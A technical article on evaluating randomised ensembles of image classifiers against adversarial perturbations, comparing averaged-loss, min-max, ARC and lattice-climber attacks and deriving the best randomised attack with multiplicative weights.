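A large budget doesn't guarantee that a common perturbation exists. Perdomo and Singer say it does once the budget exceeds the distance from the input to the farthest member's boundary, but they rely on their Theorem 3, which assumes that a common perturbation exists. In the three-member example, the farthest boundary is at 0.9, yet no perturbation of any size fools members 1 and 3 together. A budget that exceeds the distance to the farthest boundary guarantees only that the attacker can fool each member separately, so λ is at least 1/n.

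### How the gain changes with the budget

A larger budget can only add achievable patterns, so λ never falls as ε grows. It rises in steps, each at a budget where the attacker can first fool some new group of members. The table covers the three-member example and includes the worst-case loss of an equal-weight draw for comparison.

| Budget ε (ℓ2) | Largest achievable patterns | Single attack's guarantee | λ | Worst case for equal weights |
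|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | {2} | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | {1}, {2} | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.9 to 0.922 | {1}, {2}, {3} | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.922 to 1.082 | {1, 2}, {3} | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1.082 and above | {1, 2}, {2, 3} | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

When the attacker's budget is below 0.9, the defender can avoid all loss by using member 3 alone. Drawing a member with equal weights gives a loss of 1/3 once the budget reaches 0.6, because the defender sometimes draws a member that the attacker can fool.

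At 1.082 the attacker gains a new pair, but the last two columns don't change because members 1 and 3 still can't fail together, which keeps λ at 1/2. Choosing each of the two pairs half the time now fools member 2 every time and members 1 and 3 half the time, so an optimal attack doesn't have to fool all members equally often. The defender's best reply is to drop member 2 and choose randomly between members 1 and 3.

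The single attack's guarantee stays at 0 however large the budget becomes, so the gain from randomising persists. This isn't true of every ensemble. If member 3 instead erred when v_x ≥ 0.9, on the same side as member 1, the gain would be 1/2 for budgets from 0.9 up to 1.082. At 1.082 the budget would allow the perturbation (0.9, 0.6), which would fool all three members, so randomising would no longer help.

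A test at one budget is therefore a poor guide to the results at another. The gain can be zero because the budget is so small that at least one member can't be fooled, or because it is large enough to fool all the members at once. These two cases lead to opposite conclusions about the ensemble's safety.

### Why the shape of the loss matters

Randomising helps because the 0-1 loss jumps from 0 to 1 at a decision boundary. Suppose instead that every member's loss were *concave* in the perturbation, meaning that the loss at a point between two perturbations is never below the straight line joining their losses. Let v̄ be the average perturbation under a randomised attack q. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of concave functions, then gives

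$$\ell(c, \bar v) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim q}\,[\ell(c, v)] \quad \text{for every member } c.$$

The average perturbation v̄ is also within the budget, because a ball contains every average of its points. The attacker could therefore replace the mixture with v̄ and do at least as well against each member, so he would never need to randomise.

The 0-1 loss isn't concave, so averaging two perturbations can do worse than randomising between them. In the three-member example, an equal mixture of A = (0.7, 0.6) and B = (−0.9, 0) fools each member half the time, but their average, (−0.1, 0.3), fools no member.

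The result changes if the loss measures how far the perturbation moves the input past each member's boundary, with negative values when it falls short. For the three members, this loss is v_x − 0.7, v_y − 0.6 and −0.9 − v_x. The mixture of A and B has average losses of −0.8, −0.3 and −0.8, and the single perturbation (−0.1, 0.3) has the same losses. By this measure the two attacks are equally strong, although the single perturbation never causes an error.

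Attack programs rarely optimise the 0-1 loss directly, because it is flat almost everywhere and its gradient gives no direction to follow. Researchers replace it with a smoother substitute. If the attacker's payoff under the substitute is concave, the attacker gains nothing by randomising in the game that the program is solving.

Perdomo and Singer encountered such a case with linear classifiers and two labels. They used a *reverse hinge loss*, which equals a member's score when the member is right and 0 when it is wrong. The attacker's payoff falls as this loss rises and is concave in the perturbation, so no mixture can beat the best single attack in the substitute game. They found that repeated rounds of their algorithm helped little with this loss. The resulting attack left the most resistant member with 42% accuracy, compared with 15% when the algorithm used the 0-1 loss. Concavity is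 a likely explanation, though they don't offer it.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is another substitute, and it is convex in the perturbation for a linear classifier. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over a mixture of perturbations is then at least the loss at their mean, so a mixture may raise the attacker's guarantee. For neural networks, the substitute losses are generally neither concave nor convex, and theory doesn't predict whether mixing will help.

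### Min-max attacks look for one perturbation

Much of the work on attacking several models at once looks for a common perturbation rather than a mixture, usually by maximising an average over the models. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) describes two versions, one that averages the members' losses and one that averages their raw scores before computing the loss, and it adopts the second. An attack can do well on average and still fail on one member, so a *min-max* attack concentrates on the member that is hardest to fool.

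Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, write the problem as

$$\min_{v}\; \max_{w}\; \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i F_i(v) \;-\; \frac{\gamma}{2} \Big\lVert w - \frac{\mathbf{1}}{n} \Big\rVert_2^2 \Big\}.$$

Here v must stay within the budget, and F_i(v) is large when member i resists the perturbation. The weights w are non-negative and sum to 1. Without the last term, all the weight would go to whichever member is hardest to fool and could jump between members at every step. The penalty γ keeps the weights closer to equal, and a very large γ produces the ordinary average.

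Their algorithm alternates between one gradient step on the perturbation and one on the weights. In a test on four MNIST classifiers, the weight on one resistant member rose to 0.45, then fell to 0.3 as the attack began to fool it. These weights resemble those in the game between attacker and defender, but here they only guide the search, which ends with a single perturbation. Perdomo and Singer's algorithm also shifts weight towards resistant members, but it keeps the perturbation from every round and draws one at random.

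<br>

With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the averaging attack left two of the four MNIST classifiers with accuracies of 41.10% and 35.03%. The min-max attack, which concentrates on the hardest member, reduced these to 7.39% and 5.81% and was only slightly weaker against the two easier classifiers. *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (2019) adapts the idea to an attacker who can't compute gradients. Its method did better than averaging against the most resistant pairing of a model with a class of images.

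In the three-member example, if F_i is member i's score, a min-max attack minimises the largest F_i. It does this at v_x = −0.1, halfway between the thresholds for fooling members 1 and 3, where both have a score of 0.8. A perturbation there fools at most member 2, while A fools two members. When no common perturbation exists, a min-max attack may therefore be a poor guide both to λ and to the worst case against fixed weights.

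The same conflict arises in physical attacks. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) looks for one camouflage pattern that works on many models, including unseen ones. In its experiments, an earlier joint attack trained on a more dissimilar set of models transferred less well than an attack trained on a single model. The paper attributes this to gradients that cancel each other and proposes a better way to combine them. That can help an attacker find a common perturbation if one exists, but when fooling two members requires opposite changes, as with members 1 and 3, only a mixture of perturbations has a chance of fooling each.

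### How often real models share a common perturbation

The share of inputs with a common perturbation limits how much randomising can add. Published attack results give this share indirectly, since an image has a common perturbation if a single attack fools every member on it. An approximate search can miss a common perturbation, so most of the figures below are lower bounds.

| Test | Members | Norm and budget | Images with a common perturbation |
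|---|---|---|---|
| Perdomo and Singer, MNIST, three digits | 5 linear classifiers | ℓ2, 1.3 | 70% |
| Perdomo and Singer, MNIST, two digits | 5 linear classifiers | ℓ2, 2.3 | 66% |
| Perdomo and Singer, ImageNet | 5 neural networks | ℓ2, 0.8 | at least 64% |
| Wang and colleagues, MNIST | 4 neural networks | ℓ∞, 0.2 | at least 90.16% |
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 4 neural networks | ℓ∞, 0.05 | at least 84.36% |
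| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 4 neural networks, three of them different | ℓ∞, 0.03 | at least 81.17% |

Perdomo and Singer don't report the shares directly, but they can be calculated from the accuracy figures. For each of 100 images, Perdomo and Singer took the highest accuracy of any member under attack, then averaged over the images. Under a single attack, this accuracy is 0 if the attack fools all five members and 1 otherwise, so an average of 30% on the three-digit task means that the attack fooled every member on 70 images. The two MNIST shares are exact for those 100 images because the search for the best response was exact and would have found any common perturbation that existed.

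Under the best single attack, the mean accuracy over all members and images was 12%, so on the other 30 images that attack fooled about three of the five members on average. This limits λ to an average of 0.6 on those images, and the randomised attack guaranteed about 0.44.

Wang and colleagues' figures imply a smaller possible gain from randomising. On MNIST, at most 9.84% of images have no single perturbation that fools all four members, and the gain on each of those images is at most 3/4. Averaged over all images, a randomised attack could therefore improve on the best single attack's guarantee by at most 7.4 percentage points. A weak search for common perturbations makes randomising look more valuable than it is. The averaging attack, for example, fooled all four members on only 48.17% of images, which would put the limit at 38.9 points.

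The shares aren't comparable across studies. Perdomo and Singer used only images that every member labelled correctly before the attack, and they made their linear classifiers differ by hiding a random 75% of the input features from each one during training. Wang and colleagues equate an attack's success rate with 1 minus accuracy, which also counts images that a member gets wrong without an attack. Both CIFAR-10 ensembles include a classifier that was right on only 55.36% of unaltered images, so the figures for those ensembles partly reflect a poor classifier.

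Adding members makes it harder to find a perturbation that fools every member, and it can never raise λ because it only adds to the defender's options. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, tested up to ten decision trees with nearly equal accuracy, chosen to disagree as much as possible. They searched exhaustively for perturbations that fooled all the trees at once. As they added trees, accuracy under this joint attack rose for the best tree, the worst tree and the average.

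Transfer tests can be misleading about whether a single perturbation could fool several classifiers. Hsu and colleagues attacked ten image classifiers one at a time, which left the attacked model with an average accuracy of 43.95% and the other nine with 61.68%. An attack built for one model isn't designed to find a perturbation that fools the rest, so its failure to transfer doesn't show that no common perturbation exists.

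## Finding the strongest single attack on a randomised ensemble

The linear programme for λ needs a list of achievable loss patterns, which an evaluator must find by searching for perturbations. To test known weights p, an evaluator needs only the best response to them. Methods for computing the best randomised attack also rely on best responses, so a weak search makes both results unreliable. The error always makes the ensemble look safer than it is, because any perturbation the search finds does cause the loss measured for it, but the search can miss a stronger one.

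### The exact method for linear members

A linear classifier scores each label by a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant. If all members are linear, the inputs to which they give one particular list of labels form a convex region with flat sides. In their Theorem 1, Perdomo and Singer use this fact to find the best response exactly. For every list of labels s₁, …, sₙ, they look for the shortest perturbation that produces it:

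$$\begin{aligned} \text{minimise } \; & \lVert v \rVert_2^2 \\ \text{subject to } \; & c_i(x+v) = s_i \quad \text{for every member } i. \end{aligned}$$

Each constraint consists of k − 1 linear inequalities, because label sᵢ must outscore every other label. Standard software solves such a *quadratic programme* reliably. If the shortest perturbation is longer than ε, the attacker cannot reach the region. Among the reachable regions, the attacker picks the one where the fooled members have the largest total weight. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which adds more linear constraints. For the ℓ∞ norm, a limit on each coordinate replaces the objective.

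With k labels and n members there are kⁿ lists, so five members and three digits take 243 programmes per image, each with ten inequalities, while five members and two digits take 32. Perdomo and Singer conclude that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input if the number of members is fixed. However, the number of programmes grows exponentially with the number of members, and twenty members with two labels take about a million.

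The attacker can usually stop much earlier. He doesn't care what the members outside the loss pattern do, so he can drop their constraints and test sets of members from heaviest to lightest total weight. The first set he can fool gives the best response. In the three-member example with equal weights, he starts with {1, 2, 3}, whose constraints contradict each other. He then tries {1, 2}, finds A at length 0.922 and stops, because no remaining set weighs more than 2/3.

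With k > 2 labels, finding a perturbation that fools a whole set of classifiers can mean solving several programmes, because each classifier can err in k − 1 ways. For all five classifiers on the three-digit task, it takes at most 2⁵ = 32 programmes. That would be enough for the 70% of images where one perturbation fools all five.

### Is maximising the loss really hard?

Perdomo and Singer also claim that computing an optimal attack is *NP-hard* when the number of members isn't fixed, even with two labels and linear members. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size. The claim is correct, but their Theorem 2 doesn't prove it, because it concerns finding a perturbation whose loss exactly equals a given number B.

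The proof uses *Subset Sum*, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to exactly B. The input is at the origin, member i is wrong when coordinate i of the perturbation is positive, and the member weights are the numbers on the list. The attacker can raise or lower each coordinate separately, so he can fool any set of members. Causing a loss of exactly B therefore means finding weights that add up to B. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the attacker must fool only the first and third members to cause a loss of 0.7.

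An attacker has no reason to aim for exactly 0.7, because raising every coordinate on this instance fools all the members at once, for a loss of 1. Finding the maximum is trivial on the instances that make the exact problem hard.

*Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) gives the missing proof. Its Theorem 3.1 shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether any perturbation within the budget causes an expected loss of at least β. The proof reduces from the *maximum feasible subsystem* problem, which asks how many of a list of possibly conflicting linear inequalities can hold together. Each inequality becomes a member of the ensemble that errs wherever the inequality holds. The budget is large enough to reach every region the inequalities define. Because all members have equal weight, a perturbation's expected loss is the share of inequalities it satisfies.

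The difficulty in this proof comes from conflicts between members, which Perdomo and Singer's Subset Sum instance doesn't have. The difficulty also doesn't depend on carefully chosen weights. With equal weights, even the exact problem on Perdomo and Singer's instance would be easy, because the attacker would only have to count members.

This kind of hardness result concerns large instances, in which both the number of members and the dimension grow. In the plane, ten straight boundaries create at most 56 regions, not 1,024. Images have thousands of dimensions, so this lower limit doesn't apply to them, but the image ensembles discussed below have only two to eight members. With neural networks, the obstacle is that the error regions aren't convex, so even a single programme of the exact method can't be solved reliably.

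### Why gradients can lead to the wrong place

The standard attack on a neural network is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It changes the input in small steps along the gradient of a substitute loss, and moves the perturbation back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Pinot and colleagues adapted PGD to randomised ensembles by following the gradient of the members' average loss, weighted by p. A second adaptation averages the members' outputs first and follows the gradient of the resulting classifier's loss.

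If the loss were the 0-1 loss, the weighted average would be exactly the expected loss, and maximising it would be the right aim. The problem arises because the attacks use a substitute loss. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out that both gradients are sums of the members' own gradients with positive coefficients. Both attacks therefore try to fool every member at once, even if no perturbation can.

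The three-member example shows the effect. With equal weights, the average reverse hinge loss, which the attacker wants to make small, is

$$f(v) = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\max(0.7 - v_x, 0) + \max(0.6 - v_y, 0) + \max(0.9 + v_x, 0)\big].$$

Between v_x = −0.9 and v_x = 0.7, the first and third terms add to 1.6, because any progress against member 1 is lost against member 3. Once v_y reaches 0.6, the function is flat across this range. The table compares this function with the average cross-entropy, which the attacker wants to make large.

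| Perturbation | Average reverse hinge | Average cross-entropy | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.733 | 0.394 | 0 |
| (0, 0.6) | 0.533 | 0.479 | 1/3 |
| (0.23, 0.97) | 0.533 | 0.554 | 1/3 |
| A = (0.7, 0.6) | 0.533 | 0.523 | 2/3 |
| (0.75, 0.65) | 0.550 | 0.538 | 2/3 |

An attacker who starts at the origin and follows the reverse hinge loss moves straight up to (0, 0.6) and stops, having fooled only member 2. A has the same reverse hinge loss as (0, 0.6) but twice the expected loss. The perturbation (0.75, 0.65) fools members 1 and 2 by a comfortable margin, but it scores worse on the reverse hinge loss than (0, 0.6).

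Maximising the average cross-entropy doesn't help, because the average peaks near (0.23, 0.97), where only member 2 errs, and never exceeds 0.543 at a perturbation that fools two members. Running PGD for longer or from more starting points can't correct this, since the peak is in the wrong place. Averaging the outputs instead leads to (0, 1), which also fools only member 2.

Perdomo and Singer explain part of the problem with averaged outputs. A member that the attack has already fooled still contributes to the gradient, so it keeps influencing the search even though fooling it further gains nothing. A fooled member drops out of the average under the reverse hinge loss but not under cross-entropy. With cross-entropy and linear members of equal weight and scale, it even contributes more to the gradient than a member that still classifies the input correctly.

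An averaged attack can also fail completely. Suppose an ensemble has two linear members whose boundaries are each 0.7 from the input, in directions 100 degrees apart, and the attack has a budget of 1. The averaged attack moves midway between the two directions, which is only 0.64 towards each boundary, so it fools neither member. Moving straight towards either boundary would have caused a loss of 1/2.

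*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, a 2022 paper by Dbouk and Shanbhag, proves that such complete failures are possible. The proof uses two members with opposite directions and starts the attack exactly halfway between their boundaries, where the gradients cancel and the attack never moves. A random start would fix this, but it wouldn't help in the 100-degree example, where the reverse hinge loss leads to the same useless perturbation from any starting point.

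### When the relaxation is safe

If the members are linear and there are two labels, replacing the 0-1 loss with the reverse hinge loss gives a *convex relaxation*, so every local minimum is a global one. The reverse hinge loss is zero exactly when every member with positive weight errs. If a common perturbation exists, the minimum is therefore zero, and any perturbation that reaches it is a best response. A minimum above zero means that no common perturbation exists, but leaves the best response unknown. Solving this one convex problem is thus enough to determine whether a common perturbation exists, while the exact method might need to solve many programmes.

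Perdomo and Singer state in Theorem 3 that if a common perturbation exists, PGD gets within δ of the minimum hinge loss after a number of steps proportional to ε²/δ². A hinge loss close to zero doesn't guarantee a successful attack, however, because a perturbation that stops just short of every boundary has a tiny hinge loss but an expected loss of 0.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues try to close this gap in their Lemma 1, but their proof assumes that the average hinge loss can take only finitely many values, of which the smallest positive one is 1/n. The loss varies continuously, so their count of about ε²n² steps doesn't follow.

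The number of PGD steps needed to guarantee success depends on how much room the attacker has. Suppose the region within the budget where every member errs contains an ℓ2 ball of radius r. Because the loss is convex and is zero throughout that ball, a downhill step of length r reduces the squared distance to the ball's centre by more than r² whenever some member is not yet fooled. PGD with steps of length r, starting from the unaltered input, therefore fools every member in fewer than ε²/r² steps. For a budget of ε = 1, that is at most 400 steps if r is 0.05 and 10,000 if r is 0.01.

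The relaxation can make the attack much weaker if many inputs have no single perturbation that fools every classifier. On the three-digit task, Perdomo and Singer's randomised attack left a mean accuracy of 34.6% with best responses from PGD, compared with 13.4% with the exact method. Even the crude attack on the averaged classifier was slightly stronger than the PGD version, leaving a mean accuracy of 31.4%.

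### One member at a time

The same 2022 paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, introduced an attack called ARC, short for "Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers". ARC doesn't push against all members at once. For linear members it goes through the ensemble once, in order of decreasing weight, and does the following for each member:

1. It finds the direction that leads most directly to the member's boundary.
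2. It adds a multiple of that direction to the current perturbation and rescales the result to the full budget. The multiple is large enough to fool this member, if the budget allows, whatever the current perturbation is.
3. It keeps the new perturbation unless the expected loss would fall.

For neural networks, ARC replaces each member with a linear approximation around the current input, limits the size of each step, and repeats the procedure many times. If there are many labels, it can save time by checking only the nearest few boundaries. On CIFAR-100, checking only the nearest four cut the running time by a factor of more than 14 without weakening the attack.

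ARC's guarantee applies to ensembles of binary linear classifiers, at inputs that every member labels correctly. If any perturbation within the budget fools at least one member, ARC finds a perturbation that does so. The proof also shows that ARC first fools the heaviest member that the attacker can fool, and that the expected loss never falls afterwards. The final expected loss is therefore at least that member's weight, which is at least 1/n of the true maximum.

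On the three-member example, ARC doesn't do much better than this minimum. With equal weights, it starts with (1, 0), which fools member 1. For member 2, it adds 1.55 times the upward direction and rescales to get (0.54, 0.84), which fools member 2 but no longer fools member 1. Any multiple between 0.75 and 1.02 would have fooled both. The step for member 3 then moves far to the left and fools only member 3. ARC's loss is 1/3, half the maximum, for every order of the members.

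### Climbing from one loss pattern to a larger one

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues arrange the achievable loss patterns by inclusion, with larger patterns above the smaller ones they contain. They call this arrangement a lattice, and their attack, the *lattice climber*, moves upwards through it. They judge attacks on ensembles by two criteria:

- An attack is *effective* if it raises the expected loss whenever any perturbation within the budget can.
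- An attack is *maximal* if it finds a perturbation whose loss pattern can't grow, meaning that no perturbation within the budget fools the same members and another one as well.

For linear members with two labels, ARC is effective but not maximal, while the averaged-loss attack is neither. A maximal attack isn't always a best response, because an ensemble can have several patterns that can't grow, and their total weights can differ. Finding the heaviest one is the NP-hard problem described above.

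The lattice climber keeps a pool of members that it can fool with a single perturbation. It takes the members in a fixed order and, for each one, runs PGD on the average reverse hinge loss of the pool plus the new member. If PGD brings that loss to zero, the climber adds the member to the pool; otherwise, it discards the member and keeps the previous perturbation. Each step tests whether a small group has a common perturbation, and the convex relaxation is correct for this test. The attack is therefore maximal for linear members with two labels, if PGD uses a suitable step size and enough steps.

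On the three-member example with equal weights, the climber finds A if it starts with member 1 or 2. If it starts with member 3, no other member can join the pool, and it stops at B with a loss of 1/3. Taking members in decreasing order of weight guarantees the best response with two members, but not with three. With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, this order starts with member 3 and causes a loss of 0.4, whereas A causes a loss of 0.6. Trying several random orders is a better safeguard here. With equal weights, a random order misses A with probability 1/3, so five independent orders all miss it with probability 1/243.

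When the boundaries of two linear members are the same distance from the input, which attacks work depends on the angle between the directions to those boundaries. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues varied this angle from 0 to 180 degrees and found that the averaged-loss attack did better than ARC at some angles and worse at others. The table gives the expected loss for boundaries at distance 0.7, a budget of 1 and equal weights, using the reverse hinge loss for the averaged-loss attack.

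| Angle between the directions | Best response | Averaged loss | ARC | Lattice climber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 74° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| About 74° to 91° | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Above about 91° | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Neural networks have no such guarantees. For them, the lattice climber pushes each member towards its highest-scoring wrong label, accepts any change that raises the expected loss, and then rebuilds the pool from the members that are actually wrong. The number of gradients it computes grows faster with the ensemble size n than it does for the other attacks. With T steps per PGD run, it computes up to T·n(n + 1)/2 gradients, compared with T·n for the averaged-loss attack and up to 4T·n for ARC.

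### How the measured robustness fell

In 2020, Pinot and colleagues reported that a randomised ensemble kept an accuracy of 0.55 under attack on CIFAR-10, while a single network with standard *adversarial training* (training on attacked inputs) kept 0.42. They also had a theorem in favour of randomising, but the measurement relied on PGD against the averaged loss.

Two years later, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* repeated the comparison using ARC. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained new two-member ensembles by Pinot and colleagues' method, so they tested the method rather than the original networks. They trained the first member with ordinary adversarial training and the second on attacks against the first. The table shows accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

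| Network design | Single network | Ensemble, averaged-loss attack | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

Every ensemble was more accurate than its single network under the averaged-loss attack but less accurate under ARC. The same reversal happened with an ℓ2 budget and on ImageNet, where switching from the averaged-loss attack to ARC lowered the ensemble's accuracy from 35.92% to 19.54% under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The single network's accuracy was 24.33%.

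The weights may explain the poor result. The ensembles used the first member about 90% of the time, and 90% of the single ResNet-20's accuracy is 41.1%, close to the 40.71% measured with ARC. The ensemble did about as well as it would have if the second member had been wrong on every attacked image. The researchers had chosen the weights with the averaged-loss attack. When they tested other weights with ARC, accuracy was highest when the ensemble always used the first member.

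The averaged-loss attack was slightly weaker with ten random restarts, as the measured accuracy of the ResNet-20 ensemble rose from 61.10% to 62.95%. Restarts keep the perturbation with the highest average cross-entropy, which, as in the three-member example, isn't necessarily the one that makes the most members misclassify the input.

In 2025, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues compared the three attacks on ensembles trained in several ways. The training methods ADP, GAL and DVERGE are meant to give members different weaknesses, and Dbouk and Shanbhag designed BARRE for randomised ensembles. The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. A lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

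| Training | Members | Averaged-loss attack | ARC | Lattice climber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 5 | 0.2% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| GAL | 3 | 14.5% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| GAL | 8 | 3.9% | 11.7% | 15.9% |
| DVERGE | 5 | 35.3% | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Adversarial training | 5 | 47.2% | 49.2% | 42.7% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 5 | 42.2% | 44.6% | 39.9% |
| BARRE | 5 | 50.6% | 49.9% | 46.1% |

The lattice climber was the strongest attack on most of these ensembles, although it had fewer steps than the others and no restarts. On the nine ensembles with the most robust training, it lowered accuracy by 3.8 to 6.5 percentage points more than ARC did. But no attack was the strongest on every ensemble, and an evaluator who used only the lattice climber on the eight-member GAL ensemble would have overstated its accuracy by at least 12 points.

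The usual check on an attack, adding steps until the result stops changing, would have been misleading here because a search can settle in the wrong place. On the five-member ensemble that combines DVERGE with adversarial training, the averaged-loss attack levelled off at 41.9% between 500 and 1,000 steps, but the lattice climber reached 36.5% with restarts and better tuning.

Comparing orders is a more informative check, at least for the lattice climber. The researchers tried all 120 possible orders on four ensembles of five members, and ten random orders came within 0.38 percentage points of the full search. This doesn't bound the distance to the true best response, because PGD can fail in every order.

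A stronger attack for testing isn't necessarily better for training. When the members were small convolutional networks, ensembles trained against the lattice climber had 27.2% accuracy under the strongest attack tried, compared with 34.1% for ensembles trained against the averaged loss. With ResNet-20 members, the accuracies were almost equal, at 49.6% and 50.0% respectively.

### RobustBench and attack suites

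RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers by their accuracy under attack. As of 2025, according to Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, it excluded defences that use randomness when classifying an input. The reason given in the benchmark's 2020 paper was that such defences often "only make gradient-based attacks harder but do not substantially improve robustness".

Past results support that suspicion. A defence based on random input transformations won a competition at NeurIPS in 2017, but other researchers later broke it. Another defence, which combined many random transformations, had impressive reported results on ImageNet, but researchers broke it three years later.

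A randomised ensemble with known weights is easier to test than these defences because an evaluator can compute its expected loss exactly. But such ensembles share the defences' history of overstated results, and the ranking doesn't include them, so they have no standard score. Anyone judging a claim about one therefore has to check which attacks the claimant used.

RobustBench's ranking relies on AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) calls such a suite an attack ensemble, but it differs from a randomised attack. A suite tries several attacks on each input and keeps the most damaging result, so it approximates a best response, whereas a randomised attack draws only one perturbation. In the three-member example with equal weights, a suite containing A and B gives 2/3, while the coin flip gives 1/2.

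For a randomised ensemble, the suite should compute each perturbation's expected loss over all the members and only then take the maximum. An evaluator who instead runs the suite on each member separately will find that A fools members 1 and 2 and that B fools member 3. Averaging those worst cases gives a loss of 1, but no single perturbation within the budget causes an expected loss above 2/3, because the attacker must choose the perturbation before the ensemble draws a member.

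A fixed suite of attacks does not show how much stronger another attack might be. Scionis and colleagues therefore start with a large pool of attacks and measure how closely a smaller selection matches the pool's best result on each input. With a limit of 4,000 passes through the network per input, their selection for the ℓ2 norm matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences. The pool's best result only estimates the worst case, since every attack in the pool may miss the same perturbation.

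Their attacks look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, but a randomised ensemble has a different minimum perturbation size for each level of loss (0.6 and 0.922 in the three-member example with equal weights). A suite for randomised ensembles would have to record all of these sizes. It would also need attacks such as ARC and the lattice climber, because an attack that stops at the first member it fools would find only the smallest size.

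## Computing the best randomised attack

An evaluator who can find the best response to any member weights can build the best randomised attack from a series of these responses. Perdomo and Singer did this with *multiplicative weights*, which attacks the ensemble repeatedly and after each attack shifts weight towards the members that the attack failed to fool. When the ensemble has few members, solving a linear programme is usually faster and gives the exact answer.

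### Multiplicative weights, step by step

The procedure deals with one input at a time. A number β, between 0 and 1/2, sets how quickly the weights move.

1. Give each of the n members the weight 1/n.
2. Find the best response to the current weights and record it.
3. Multiply the weight of every member that this attack fools by 1 − β, leave the other weights alone, and rescale them all to add up to 1.
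4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are T recorded attacks.
5. Return the randomised attack that draws one of the T recorded attacks with equal probability.

Repeats count, so an attack that turns up in 12 of 30 rounds has a probability of 0.4 in the final draw.

On the three-member example with a budget of 1 and β = 1/2, two rounds are enough:

| Round | Weights | Best response | Its expected loss |
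|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | A | 2/3 |
| 2 | (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | B, tied with A | 1/2 |

Attack A fools members 1 and 2, so their weights halve, and after rescaling member 3 has half the total weight. Attack B then fools member 3, so its weight halves, which makes the weights equal again, and the cycle restarts. The resulting randomised attack uses A and B with probability 1/2 each, so it fools each member with probability 1/2.

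Perdomo and Singer give no rule for breaking ties like the one in round 2, but the choice affects the attack's guarantee. If the search returns A a second time, the attack after two rounds is A alone, which never fools member 3, and B first appears in round 3. If ties always go to A, the attack after 30 rounds consists of 16 copies of A and 14 of B, and its guarantee is 0.467 instead of 0.5.

### Why the procedure works

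The proof tracks the total weight before rescaling. Perdomo and Singer use the version in *The Multiplicative Weights Update method*, a chapter of Kale's 2007 thesis. Every member starts at weight 1, so the total is n. Let M_t be the expected loss of the attack found in round t against that round's weights, and let L_i be the number of rounds in which the attack fools member i.

In round t, a fraction M_t of the total weight belongs to fooled members and shrinks by the factor 1 − β, so the total shrinks by the factor 1 − βM_t. Member i's own weight ends at (1 − β) to the power L_i, and one member's weight can't exceed the total:

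$$(1-\beta)^{L_i} \;\le\; n\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\beta M_t) \;\le\; n\,\exp\Big(-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T} M_t\Big).$$

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that −ln(1 − β) is at most β + β² when β ≤ 1/2, gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} M_t \;\le\; \frac{L_i}{T} + \beta + \frac{\ln n}{\beta T}.$$

The left side is at least λ because each attack is a best response, which achieves at least the game value against any weights. L_i/T is the probability that the returned attack fools member i, so the attack fools each member with probability at least λ minus the last two terms. With β = δ/2 and 4 ln n / δ² rounds, those two terms add up to δ.

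For five members and an error of 0.1, that means β = 0.05 and 644 rounds. Increasing the ensemble to twenty members raises the number of rounds only to 1,199, but halving the error quadruples it.

The same inequality also yields good weights for the defender. Kale's chapter takes the weights from the round in which the best response did the least damage. Against those weights, every attack does at most λ + δ damage.

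### What thirty rounds guarantee

Perdomo and Singer ran 30 rounds in all their experiments, with β = √(ln n / T), which is 0.23 for five members. This choice makes the two error terms equal, and they sum to 0.46. If the true game value were 0.5, the theorem would guarantee only an attack that fools each member at least 4% of the time.

The theorem's bound overestimates the error even in the worst case. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, tightens the step that bounds the total weight and reduces the guaranteed error of the same 30 rounds to 0.24. The tighter bound also works best with a much larger β. With five members and β at about 0.33, 81 rounds are enough to guarantee an error of 0.1, which is an eighth of the usual number of rounds.

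But an evaluator doesn't have to rely on any of these formulas, since the run itself produces a bound on each side:

$$\min_i \frac{L_i}{T} \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; \min_t M_t.$$

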